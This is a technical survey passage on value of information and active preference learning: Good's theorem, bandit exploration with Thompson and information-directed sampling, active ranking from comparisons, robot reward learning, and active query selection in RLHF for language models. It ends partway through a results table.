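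The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that an agent that is unsure how it will update can be rationally required to refuse free, relevant information. For example, an agent that might treat a random answer as a firm preference can do worse after asking than before.

Good's theorem also assumes that exactly one of a set of non-overlapping answers will arrive and that the agent will know which one. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with 60 unmarked positions, where a glance narrows the hand's position only to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, so an even number seems twice as likely as an odd one. A bet that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the number is even then looks attractive, but it loses. When the number is even,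 the same bet on odd looks attractive and loses, so anyone who looks before betting is sure to lose 60 cents. The example requires that a person can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is, which philosophers dispute. Ahmed and Salow argue only that Good's theorem can't be a platitude if it depends on how that dispute turns out.

Finally, the theorem depends on the agent's decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if she predicts that the chooser will take just that box and leave an open box containing $1,000. An agent that follows evidential decision theory picks the act it would most like to learn it had chosen. Skyrms points out that such an agent would refuse a free look into the closed box. It expects that after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, which is evidence that the closed box is empty.

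Schwarz also has a case against causal decision theory, which judges acts by their effects. A psychologist predicts which of two boxes a chooser would take without any evidence, and puts $1 in that box. If her prediction is right, a chooser without evidence wins $1. A chooser given a note that names the right box with 90% reliability would follow the note, and so would win only 90 cents on average.

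For an agent asking someone about flights, the first two assumptions are much more likely to fail than the others. Noisy evidence alone is not a problem, because Graves extended the theorem to evidence that shifts an agent's probabilities without making anything certain.

### When to stop asking

Under Good's theorem, an agent has no reason to stop asking questions, but real questions annoy the person answering them. Asking before deciding is better than deciding now only when the question's expected value is greater than the dollar value of that annoyance. The agent should ask the $300 question if it would cause the traveller less than $44 worth of annoyance. After that, it should stop, because no other answer about her threshold could change the booking.

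The calculation is different when the agent expects to make many bookings. If its estimate of her threshold is off by e dollars, it makes the wrong choice for surcharges that fall between the estimate and the truth. That happens in a fraction e/1,024 of bookings and costs an average of e/2 each time, so the expected loss per booking is

e² / 2,048

When her answers waver with a scale of $50, the expected value of e² after n well-placed questions is about 10,000/n. Over M bookings, the total cost of the questions and the mistakes is therefore about

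cn + 4.9M/n

which is smallest when n = √(4.9M/c). For 100 bookings and questions that cost $1 each, the agent should ask about 22 questions, plus a few at the start to find the right region. At that point, one more question would save about as much as it costs. Four times as many bookings would justify only twice as many questions.

An agent can stop too early if it stops as soon as no single question would help enough to justify asking it. Russo and Van Roy give a simple example, adapted here to airlines. The traveller enjoys half her flights on the airline she normally uses. There is a 20% chance that she would enjoy three quarters of her flights on a new airline, and an 80% chance that she would enjoy only one quarter. Suppose she has already flown with the new airline several times, and the agent can ask about those flights one at a time.

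One answer can't change the agent's choice. If she enjoyed the first flight, the chance that the airline is good rises from 20% to 43%, and the chance that she would enjoy her next flight with it rises from 35% to 46%, still below the 50% needed to justify switching. If she also enjoyed the second, the chance that she would enjoy the next one rises to 60%, and the agent should switch. Being willing to ask two questions therefore raises the share of future flights that she enjoys by about 1.6 percentage points on average, even though the first question alone has no value.

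A fully correct rule has to consider every sequence of questions that might follow. If V(b) is the value of having beliefs b, then

V(b) = max( best action now, best question's −c + average V after its answer )

Solving this exactly is usually impractical. Russo and Van Roy describe a partial fix by Frazier and Powell, in which the agent considers asking the same question several times. That would work for the airline, but it can still fail when the agent has to combine answers to different questions.

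### When each query is also an action

Sometimes the agent can learn only by acting. If the traveller has never flown with the new airline, the agent has to book a flight to find out whether she likes it, at the risk of giving her a bad one. Robbins's gambler with two coins faces the same problem. The standard measure of the resulting losses is regret, the total difference between what the best option would have earned and what the agent's choices earned.

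An agent in this position might want to identify the best option or to get good results while learning. Suppose the traveller often visits a city with ten hotels and rates each stay from 0 to 1. The best hotel averages 0.05 more than its closest rival and 0.5 more than each of the other eight. Telling apart two hotels whose averages differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² stays at each, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A gap of 0.05 therefore takes about 400 stays at each hotel, and a gap of 0.5 takes about 4.

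Telling the top two hotels apart takes 400 stays at each. An agent that fixes an even plan in advance doesn't know which two hotels have such similar ratings, so it has to stay 400 times at each of the ten, or 4,000 times in total. An adaptive agent can drop a hotel as soon as the ratings rule it out, so it needs 400 stays at each of the top two and 4 at each of the other eight, or about 832 in total.

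Under the even plan, each of the 3,200 stays at the eight bad hotels adds 0.5 to the regret, and the total is about 1,620. The adaptive plan's regret is about 36. It uses about a fifth as many stays but has about 1/45 of the regret, because the stays it avoids are the worst ones.

Even the adaptive plan spends most of its stays trying to tell apart two nearly equal hotels. If the traveller will make only 100 more visits, always choosing the slightly worse one would lose her 5 points in total, so the agent should rule out the eight bad hotels and spend little effort on finding out which of the top two is better. If it is publishing a recommendation for thousands of other people, it may still need the remaining stays to find out.

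### Thompson sampling

Suppose the agent can learn about the new airline only by booking it. The new airline has a 35% chance of giving her an enjoyable flight, compared with 50% for her usual one. An agent that always books the better-looking option never tries the new airline, and flights on the usual one give it no new evidence. As a result, she misses out on an average of 0.05 enjoyable flights per trip forever. Russo and Van Roy show that the knowledge gradient, a rule based on how much a single observation would improve the next decision, fails in the same way.

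A fixed rule that depends only on the agent's current beliefs can't solve this problem for every starting belief. If the agent ever books the usual airline, its beliefs don't change, so it books the usual airline on every later trip. If it never does, it keeps booking the new airline even when that airline is bad. The agent therefore needs some randomness or a rule that changes over time.

Thompson sampling adds the randomness as follows:

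1. Draw one hypothesis at random, according to the agent's current beliefs.
2. Take the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. Update the beliefs with the result, and repeat.

The agent chooses each action with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one. At first, it books the new airline on 20% of trips. A good flight raises this to 43%, and a bad one lowers it to 8%. In an alternative, the upper-confidence-bound method, the agent calculates the highest plausible average for each option and chooses the option with the highest value. With both methods, the agent keeps trying only the options that might still be the best.

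This also means that neither method ever takes an action that is certain not to be the best, however much it would reveal. In an example from Russo and Van Roy, one of K options gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. Another action always gives less than 1, but the size of its reward identifies the good option. Thompson sampling never takes that action and tries the options one by one instead. With 100 options, it makes about 50 mistakes on average, while starting with the revealing action would mean about one.

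Asking a question often earns no reward by itself. For an agent that makes bookings, a question doesn't book anything, so it is never the most rewarding action. If the agent used Thompson sampling to choose between bookings and questions, it would never ask a question.

### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy propose information-directed sampling to fix this. On each trip, the agent picks the probabilities π of its actions that minimise

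Δ(π)² / g(π)

where Δ is the expected regret on this trip and g is the expected information gain about which action is best. Because g counts only information about the best action, the agent doesn't pay to learn things that wouldn't affect its choices. In the shop example, it displays every product and stops experimenting.

For the airlines, the usual one has an expected regret of 0.05 and an information gain of zero, and the new one has a regret of 0.20 and a gain of 0.12 bits. If the agent books the new airline with probability q, the ratio is

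(0.05 + 0.15q)² / 0.12q

The ratio grows without limit as q approaches zero, so the agent always explores a little. The ratio is smallest at q = 1/3, whereas Thompson sampling uses q = 1/5. Russo and Van Roy show that the agent never needs to mix more than two actions, however many are available.

Suppose an agent can try any of 100 options or take a separate action that reveals which option is best. The revealing action gives 6.6 bits of information, while trying an option gives 0.08 bits at nearly the same regret, so information-directed sampling chooses the revealing action first. In another example, the agent must find the one valuable feature among d and can test several features at once. Thompson sampling tests them one at a time and may need d tries, while information-directed sampling uses binary search and needs log₂ d.

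Russo and Van Roy prove a bound on the expected regret of information-directed sampling. The bound depends on the initial uncertainty about which action is best, which can be much smaller than the uncertainty about everything else. In their simulations, information-directed sampling also did better than Thompson sampling and upper-confidence-bound methods on standard problems where those methods were already known to work well. However, the information gain can be hard to compute when there are many actions.

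The method also assumes many future trips, because its probabilities depend on the agent's beliefs and not on how many trips remain. On the traveller's last trip, booking the new airline would reduce her chance of an enjoyable flight from 50% to 35%, and she would have no later trip on which to use what she learned. With its initial beliefs, the agent would still book it a third of the time.

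## Learning a person's preferences from comparisons

People can often say which of two options they prefer even when they couldn't score either one. But comparisons give an agent far more possible questions, because 100 hotels form 4,950 pairs. The number it has to ask depends on how much one answer implies about the other pairs.

### Ranking a hundred hotels

Suppose the agent wants the traveller's full ranking of 100 hotels, and she never makes a mistake. If the agent fixes its list of questions in advance, it has to include all 4,950 pairs, because any two hotels might be neighbours in her ranking, and only a direct comparison can settle the order of neighbours.

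An adaptive agent can insert the hotels one at a time into a sorted list, using binary search to find each hotel's place. This takes at most 573 comparisons. No method can do much better if every order is possible, because there are 100! orders and log₂(100!) is about 525.

To do better, the agent has to know how her preferences are related. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) assumes that every item has a known position in a d-dimensional space, and that a person prefers items closer to some ideal point. For hotels, the two dimensions might be size and distance from the city centre. The agent knows each hotel's position but not the traveller's ideal point.

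This assumption rules out most orders. If only distance from the centre matters, she can never rank the middle one of three hotels last. With two dimensions, four hotels generally have 18 possible orders instead of 24. Jamieson and Nowak give a formula for the number of possible rankings, which produces these figures for 100 hotels:

| Dimensions | Possible rankings | Fewest comparisons that could identify any ranking |
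|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,951 | 13 |
| 2 | 12.1 million | 24 |
| 3 | 19.4 billion | 35 |
| 99 or more | 100! | 525 |

The minimum grows roughly as 2d·log₂ n, which is 27 for two dimensions, slightly above the exact figure.

On the map, each comparison is a question about which side of a line the ideal point is on. The line runs midway between the two hotels, at right angles to the line joining them. The 4,950 lines cut the map into 12.1 million cells, one for each ranking, and the agent has to find the cell that contains the ideal point.

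The algorithm takes the hotels in random order and compares each new one with those before it. It asks the traveller only if both answers are still possible, which is the selective sampling rule of Cohn and his colleagues. In two dimensions, the number of cells that k hotels divide the map into grows as k⁴, but the number of cells that a new line crosses grows only as k². The chance that a new line crosses the cell containing the ideal point is therefore about 1/k². A new hotel brings k lines, so it needs about 1/k questions on average. Summed over all n hotels, the average number of questions grows as log n. For d dimensions, Jamieson and Nowak prove that this average is at most a constant times d·log n when all rankings are equally likely.

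In the worst case, the algorithm needs many more questions. Some arrangements of 100 hotels contain a cell with 99 sides, and the agent has to ask at least 99 questions to confirm that the ideal point is inside it. But in simulations with 100 randomly placed items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never asked more than twice the minimum.

Random comparisons do much worse. To be sure of the ranking, the agent has to ask about every line that borders the right cell. In two dimensions there are at least two of these, so the probability that m random pairs include them all is at most about (m/4,950)². The agent therefore needs at least 3,500 comparisons for an even chance of success, and at least 4,825 for a 95% chance.

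That comparison puts random questions at a disadvantage because it requires every pair to be in the right order. If the agent can accept 1% of pairs in the wrong order, a few hundred random comparisons should be enough, based on the passive rate of d/ε.

### When some comparisons are wrong

If the traveller's mistakes are independent from one answer to the next, the agent can repeat each question and take the majority answer. To be 95% sure of the whole ranking of 100 hotels with a 20% error rate, Jamieson and Nowak's bound calls for 57 answers to every question the algorithm asks.

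But a person may give the same wrong answer every time, which Jamieson and Nowak call a persistent error. The agent then can't be sure of recovering the exact ranking, however often it asks. If two possible rankings differ only in the order of one pair, the agent can tell them apart only by the person's answer about that pair, so its choice between them can't be more reliable than that answer.

Their solution is to compare A and B through other hotels that probably lie between them. If the traveller prefers A to C and C to B, that counts as a vote for A over B. The votes come from different pairs, so one persistent mistake spoils only one vote. If there are too few hotels between A and B, the algorithm skips the new hotel. The result is an approximate ranking, in which the expected fraction of pairs in the wrong order shrinks roughly as (log n)/n.

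The experiment used 100 audio signals and people's judgments of how similar each one was to the others. Each signal served in turn as the ideal point, and the algorithm had to rank the rest by similarity to it. With a two-dimensional map, it asked about 14.5% of the pairs, or roughly 700, and put 31% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for guessing. With three dimensions, it asked about 18.5% of the pairs and got 29% wrong.

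Most of this error comes from the map. Even with the ideal point in the right place, the two-dimensional map did not match 23% of the listeners' judgments, so the algorithm added only 8 percentage points of error. But 700 questions is more than the 573 needed to sort 100 items, whatever their order, when the answers are reliable. With real judgments and an imperfect map, the geometry saved far fewer questions than the drop from 525 to 24 suggests. The test also had no comparison with randomly chosen questions.

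Without a map, the agent has to learn about each hotel separately. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) scores each item by its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. To find the top k items from random comparisons, an agent needs on the order of

n·log n / Δ²

answers, where Δ is the difference in score between the last item to make the cut and the first to miss it. As in the earlier example with ten hotels, an adaptive agent can drop an item once its place is clear, so each item costs only about one over its own squared distance from the cut.

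Suppose the agent wants the ten best of 100 hotels. The tenth and eleventh differ by 2 percentage points, and the other 98 are each 20 points from the cutoff between them. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, random comparisons require 250,000 answers and adaptive ones require 7,450. If every hotel were 2 points from the cutoff, both methods would require about 250,000.

The paper also proves that assuming the Bradley-Terry model saves at most a logarithmic factor here. The model describes how reliable each comparison is, but unlike the map, it doesn't help the agent predict the value of one hotel from what it knows about another.

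### Asking about a robot's movements

Robots have a similar problem, with a much larger set of options. It's hard for a person to demonstrate a movement on a robot arm with many joints, and also hard to say how many points the movement deserves. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, therefore ask people to compare two trajectories, where a trajectory is the whole course of a movement. The robot learns a reward function, which gives each trajectory a value, in four steps:

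1. Describe each trajectory ξ by a list of features Φ(ξ), such as its speed and its distance from obstacles, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum, R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ).
2. Start with a probability distribution over the possible weights w.
3. Choose two trajectories and ask the person which is better.
4. Multiply the probability of each w by the chance that someone with those weights would give that answer, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one, and return to step 3.

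Suppose a robot that clears plates describes its movements by two features, speed and clearance, and considers three sets of weights equally likely for a person's preferences, (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). It shows her a fast movement with no clearance, with features (1, 0), and a slow one with plenty, with features (0, 1). Under the Bradley-Terry model, she would choose the slow movement with probability 12%, 50% or 88%, respectively, under the three sets of weights. If she chooses it, the robot's probabilities for the three sets become 8%, 33% and 59%.

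The linear reward plays the same role as the hotel map. Every comparison gives the robot information about the same few weights, which it can then use to predict her answers about trajectories she has never seen.

Sadigh and colleagues' system creates new trajectories instead of choosing from a fixed collection. It considers only trajectories that the robot or vehicle could physically carry out, and picks the pair expected to remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. In a driving simulation, this method found the right reward faster than methods that weren't active or didn't create their own queries. They also ran a study with people.

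### Questions that people can answer

Removing volume is the same as halving the version space when people never make mistakes, but it can fail when their answers are noisy. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that the method gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical trajectories.

The reason is that volume removal measures how far the total probability falls below one in step 4, after the robot multiplies by the chance of the answer and before it rescales. If the two trajectories are identical, each answer has a 50% chance whatever the person wants. Every set of weights then loses half its probability, so the total falls by half, which is the largest expected drop a two-option question can produce. Rescaling restores exactly the beliefs the robot had before.

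Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal worked in practice because the optimisation is hard, so the search usually stops at another question before it reaches the useless one with the top score.

Even when the options are not identical, they may be too similar for a person to compare. In one example, a robot assigns equal probability to every ideal speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal would select a comparison of 4.9 and 5.1 because the answer would split the range in half, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

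Suppose each metre per second away from the ideal speed lowers an option's value to the person by one unit. The robot can't predict whether she will choose 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, or whether she will choose 2 or 8 m/s. But asking her to choose between 2 and 8 gives about 0.76 bits of information about her ideal speed, compared with about 0.007 bits for 4.9 and 5.1, because for most ideal speeds it is obvious to her whether 2 or 8 is better.

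Bıyık and colleagues therefore choose queries by information gain, which gives identical trajectories the lowest possible score, zero. Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal.

They compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, including driving, tossing objects into baskets and reaching past obstacles, using 100 randomly generated reward functions for each. Information gain learned faster on all four tasks and led to fewer wrong answers, especially in the early questions. Its rate of wrong answers was only slightly lower than with random questions.

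Some of the simulated people could also answer "About Equal", and they gave this answer 46% of the time when shown two identical trajectories. The option improved volume removal because identical trajectories no longer got the top score, but learning was still faster with information gain.

The researchers then tested the method with real people, 15 for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a Fetch robot with a movable arm. Each participant first ranked the features, which was meant to keep their answers consistent. They then answered 30 questions, half from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one.

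On a seven-point scale, participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. They also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, though the difference was statistically significant only in the two simulations. At the end, participants in the simulations saw the best trajectory under each learned reward, and they significantly preferred the one based on the reward learned from information-gain questions.

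The study gives good evidence that information gain is a better rule than volume removal for choosing questions for people. But both rules are active, so the study doesn't measure how much either one improves on random questions.

Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when the result is negative for every remaining question. The penalty can reflect how long a question takes or how hard it is to interpret. They present this stopping rule as optimal, but it can stop too early because it is based on only the next question, as in the new airline example.

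### Learning only what affects behaviour

Information gain can favour a question that affects no decision, as with the $650 surcharge earlier. Suppose the agent will book only short flights, which don't have flat beds. It doesn't know whether the traveller prefers an aisle seat or whether she values a flat bed. Each question offers one bit, but only the one about the aisle seat can affect a booking.

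Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer define when two rewards are similar enough. They might count as similar if they rank a set of trajectories in the same way, or if they predict the same answers to a set of questions. The method then picks the query that should make the remaining candidates most similar by that definition:

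1. Draw pairs of candidate rewards from the current beliefs.
2. Measure how similar the two rewards in each pair are.
3. For each possible query and answer, give more weight to the pairs in which both rewards predict that answer.
4. Ask the query with the highest expected similarity.

After a question about flat beds, two of the remaining candidates picked at random would still differ on the traveller's seat half the time. After a question about her seat, all the remaining candidates would lead to the same bookings, so the method picks that question.

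Wilde, Kulić and Smith had earlier proposed looking for two plausible rewards that would be especially harmful to confuse, and asking the person to compare the best trajectory under each. Ellis and colleagues point out that this requires a way to find the best trajectory for any reward, which may take a lot of computation.

They tested their own method by learning rewards in one setting and using them in another. In one experiment, the questions were about a Sawyer robot arm feeding a patient, but the learned reward was for a different arm, a Jaco. In another, the questions compared comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary advice, and they used the learned reward to judge comments from a philosophy forum. A third experiment used artificial data with 15 features, 10 of which had a different distribution in the new setting.

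The method beat information gain in all three experiments, by up to 85%. But all the answers came from simulated people. In the Reddit experiment, the comments were real but the views about good writing were randomly generated. The simulated people also followed the choice model that the method assumes, and about 95% of their answers matched their true preferences. So the experiments test whether asking about relevant differences helps when the model of the person is right, and real people may not fit that model as well.

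The theoretical guarantees are also weaker than they first appear. Bıyık and colleagues offered a proof that greedily choosing the question with the highest expected information gain is close to optimal, but Ellis and colleagues cite later work as finding no known guarantee for this approach. Ellis and colleagues' own guarantee applies only if the similarity measure has adaptive submodularity, Golovin and Krause's term for a diminishing-returns property. Ellis and colleagues note that the scores commonly used in active reward learning don't have this property.

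### Neural reward models

If the reward is linear in a few features, the robot can track its beliefs about every weight. A neural network has far too many weights for that, so the usual substitute is a form of query by committee. The committee is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues (2017) used this approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early demonstration that a system can learn games and simulated movements from a reward model trained on people's comparisons. They asked about the pairs of short clips on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. Compared with choosing pairs at random, this gave mixed results, and they concluded that it hurt performance on some tasks. They called the method a crude approximation and said the ideal would be to choose queries by their expected value of information.

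A good reward model may not help, partly because the system doesn't use all of it at once. In this kind of training, the policy, the rule the system uses to choose its actions, improves in small steps. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that queries chosen to improve the reward model overall may concern behaviour the current policy never produces. If a simulated robot is still learning to stand, comparing two ways of running could resolve a lot of the ensemble's disagreement without helping the robot stand.

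One proposal is to ask the person about clips of the policy's recent behaviour. This is close to what Ellis and colleagues do, except that the relevant behaviour changes during training. An agent that asks only about recent behaviour has to keep asking as the policy improves, because earlier answers may provide little information about the situations it reaches later.

### Comparisons whose winner is still in doubt

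More recent work on language models has returned to linear rewards and classical experimental design. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) considers a fixed set of response pairs, each described by a list of numbers z. The difference in value between the two responses is zᵀθ, for some unknown weights θ. The goal is to predict the preferred response in every pair, which requires only the sign of each difference.

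Among classical designs, D-optimality reduces the overall uncertainty about the weights, and G-optimality reduces the largest uncertainty about any pair. Zhao and Jun object that both depend on how wide a pair's confidence interval is, but not on where it lies. Suppose the difference for one pair is between 0.5 and 3.5, and for another between −0.4 and 0.6. G-optimality favours a question about the first pair because its interval is three times as wide. But the first response in that pair is already clearly better, while either response could be better in the second pair.

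Their greedy rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

D − |estimated difference|

where D is half the width of the interval. This score is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 for the first pair and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for the second, so the learner asks about the second. A negative score means that the interval no longer includes zero and the winner is settled.

To see how much this can save, suppose there are d pairs and an answer about one says nothing about the others. The difference is 1 in all but one of the pairs, so people choose the better response 73% of the time. In the last pair it is only ε. G-optimality spreads its questions almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs. The totals, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, are

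d/ε² for G-optimality and d + 1/ε² for the greedy rule.

With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 questions against 200.

Zhao and Jun also describe a second, more elaborate algorithm with a bound that adapts to the problem. If λ is the share of questions given to each pair and H(λ) is the resulting Fisher information matrix, the main term in the bound is proportional to

ρ* = min over λ of max over pairs of zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (zᵀθ)²

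The numerator is the variance of the estimated difference, and the denominator is the true difference squared. The best plan minimizes the largest of these ratios, so it estimates most precisely the pairs whose two responses are nearly equal. Zhao and Jun prove a lower bound for any method that is reliably correct. The bound matches ρ* up to a constant that depends on the most lopsided pair. The constant is small if people prefer the better response at most 88% of the time in every pair, but reaches about 19 if they prefer it 99.3% of the time in some pair.

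The full bound has other terms, which can be very large. For 100 pairs in 15 dimensions, the formula for the warm-up stage alone requires about five million answers to be 95% sure of success. The algorithm must also ask all its questions again at the end, because its confidence intervals are valid only for questions chosen without using the answers. If people repeat their earlier answers, the second round adds no information. The version that Zhao and Jun tested starts with 75 answers and skips the final repetition.

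A bigger question is whether it's worth finding the winner of every pair. In the example with an ε of 0.1, people choose the better response in one pair only 52.5% of the time, yet that pair takes about half of the greedy rule's 200 questions. Choosing the wrong response there would hardly matter to them. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should capture fine distinctions as well as pick the best response, but under their goal, a mistake on a near-tie counts as much as any other.

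This also seems to conflict with Bıyık and colleagues' advice to ask easy questions. Both rules avoid identical options, which Zhao and Jun's rule never picks while any winner is still in doubt. They differ when the learner knows that a pair is close but not which response is better. With information gain, the learner moves on once another question would reveal more about the weights, while with Zhao and Jun's rule it keeps asking until it finds a winner. It would never finish if two different responses were exactly equal in value, but Zhao and Jun's theory excludes that case.

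Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless responses. They used a small language model, Gemma 2, to turn the text into numbers, and trained only a linear reward on those numbers. The rule selected 50 pairs at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, the resulting reward predicted people's choices more accurately than rewards trained with five other methods, including random selection and D-optimality. D-optimality did well early on and then stalled, while choosing the pairs closest to a tie started slowly and eventually almost caught up.

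They also used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and scored the choices with two larger reward models. Their method had higher average scores than all five alternatives at every budget they tried, but its lead over D-optimality was smaller than its lead over some of the others, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

They tested the more elaborate algorithm on an artificial set of 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. After 20,000 answers, an average of 200 per pair, it had determined the winner in more pairs than any of the other five methods. The method that chose the pairs closest to a tie did worst by a wide margin. The hard pairs all depended on nearly the same combination of weights, so this method repeatedly tested that combination and gathered too little information about the others to determine the winner in many of the easy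 pairs.

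## Measured gains in training language models

Zhao and Jun chose among pairs of responses that already existed. A developer training a language model can also have the model write new responses for people to compare. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes two responses to a prompt, a person picks the better one, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

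Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. It uses the language model's own probabilities as the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. If training has made a response ten times as likely as it was at the start, its reward is 2.3β. Training on each labelled pair raises the reward of the preferred response relative to the other one.

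### What the learner can choose

A model that learns from comparisons can choose the prompt, the two responses, the judge who compares them, and whether to ask for a comparison. A travel assistant might request a comparison of responses about a cancelled flight instead of a packing list, or skip a comparison because one response is obviously better. The experiments below vary the prompt, the responses and the decision to ask, but each run uses a single judge, so they don't measure the benefit of choosing the judge.

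Comparisons can be more useful when they use responses from the current model. Once the assistant has learned to write 100-word answers, comparisons between its old 300-word answers reveal little about which 100-word answer is better. Similarly, a robot still learning to stand gains little from questions about running. Offline training takes all its comparisons from the starting model, while online training takes them from the current one.

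Online training is adaptive under Castro and Nowak's definition even if it picks pairs at random, because earlier labels change the model that generates the next responses. Random selection doesn't target informative questions, but a learner can do so by choosing the pairs for which its reward model's predictions are least certain.

Neither approach helps if the model almost never writes a good response. If one in 1,000 responses is good, a set of 16 contains a good one only 1.6% of the time, and no rule for choosing among them can make up for that. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore change what the model writes. They describe each pair of responses by a list of features and track which combinations of features earlier comparisons have covered. During training, the model gets a bonus for responses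 with poorly covered combinations. They report that this method consistently beat several strong alternatives.

### Four ways to use 200,000 prompts

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested both fresh responses and uncertain pairs. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained on examples to follow instructions but had not been through RLHF. They used 200,000 prompts for training, on subjects such as coding, maths and summarisation, and kept back 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test.

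The questions were answered by a reward model instead of people. It was built on a much larger system, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human choices. It gave each response a value, and its answers were drawn at random using the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to those values. The same reward model was used to calculate the win rate, which is the average probability that it prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's, so 50% means no improvement.

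Prompts arrive in batches of 64, with one comparison for each prompt. The four algorithms use them as follows:

1. Offline RLHF collects all its labels on responses from the starting model, fits a reward model, and then trains the language model.
2. Periodic RLHF repeats that process every 400 batches, using all the labels so far. The newest language model writes the next responses.
3. Online RLHF updates both models after every batch. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compares two of them picked at random.
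4. Information-directed exploration also starts with 16 responses, but asks about the pair whose comparison the reward model is most uncertain about.

An ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model measures that uncertainty. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. For each pair, every network predicts the chance that the judge will choose the first response, and the algorithm picks the pair with the greatest variance in these predictions. This variance, like information gain, is zero for two identical responses. Russo and Van Roy's information-directed sampling weighs information against regret, but this algorithm does not.

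In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The periodic and plain online versions also did much better than offline training, but Asghari and colleagues quantify the savings in labels only for the information-directed version. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, describes the other two as helpful but not enough to close the gap.

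So the tenfold saving comes from all the changes combined. The periodic version could not have contributed much at 20,000 labels, because it collects 25,600 before its first update. The comparison between the last two algorithms comes closest to isolating the effect of how pairs are chosen, but the information-directed version also has a larger output layer in its reward model. Asghari and colleagues say a similar layer didn't improve the other algorithms.

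Some of the gain also comes from keeping online training stable. Models trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. In the basic update, if the reward model gives a response probability p of beating its rival, that response gets a training signal of p − ½ and the rival gets ½ − p, so the two signals cancel. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to each signal. This leaves a net push of 2ε towards responses like those the model already writes. Stopping early or using a lower learning rate also avoids the collapse, but both gave worse results.

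### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that with a million labels, their algorithm would match offline RLHF with a billion. This thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve of the form

w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

to each algorithm's win rate w after n labels, and extended both curves. The exponent b describes how quickly the win rate closes in on 100%.

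If b₁ is the exponent for the information-directed version and b₀ the one for offline RLHF, the saving grows as n raised to the power b₁/b₀ − 1. The saving rises from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million only if b₁/b₀ is about 2.2. Small errors in this ratio matter a lot, since a ratio of 1.8 would give a saving of about 230 at a million labels, and 2.5 would give about 3,500.

A saving that grows with the amount of data isn't implausible. For Castro and Nowak's thresholds with κ = 2, the corresponding ratio of exponents is 1.5. But a billion offline labels is 5,000 times the number in the experiment, and the fitted formula assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. If the information-directed version's win rate levels off first, the saving could stop growing or shrink. The tenfold saving at 20,000 labels doesn't depend on this extrapolation.

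### Choosing from thirty models' responses

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested pair selection without fresh responses by drawing every response from a fixed set of 30 open-weight models. The models came from 12 families and had between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt in UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000, and a selection rule picked two of the 30 responses to each prompt.

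The judge, a 235-billion-parameter language model, scored each response for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. The response with the higher average counted as preferred. These labels updated an ensemble reward model that guided the next selections.

Some rules select pairs of responses for uncertainty and others for a large difference in quality. Suppose the reward model gives the responses in one pair scores of 3 and 1, each give or take 0.5. The gap is then between 1 and 3, and the first response has a 73% to 95% chance of winning. In a second pair, both responses score 2, give or take 1, so the gap is between −2 and 2, and the first response has a 12% to 88% chance of winning. The InfoMax rule selects the second pair because its range of probabilities is wider. DeltaUCB, one of two new rules that Melikidze and colleagues propose, selects the first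 because the top of its range is higher.

The researchers tested each rule's dataset in two ways, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model each time. For one test, they fine-tuned a language model with DPO and averaged its gains on four benchmarks. For the other, they trained a new reward model and tested how well it identified better responses. The table gives the gains in points out of 100.

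| Rule | Pair it selects | Responses judged per prompt | Language model | Reward model |
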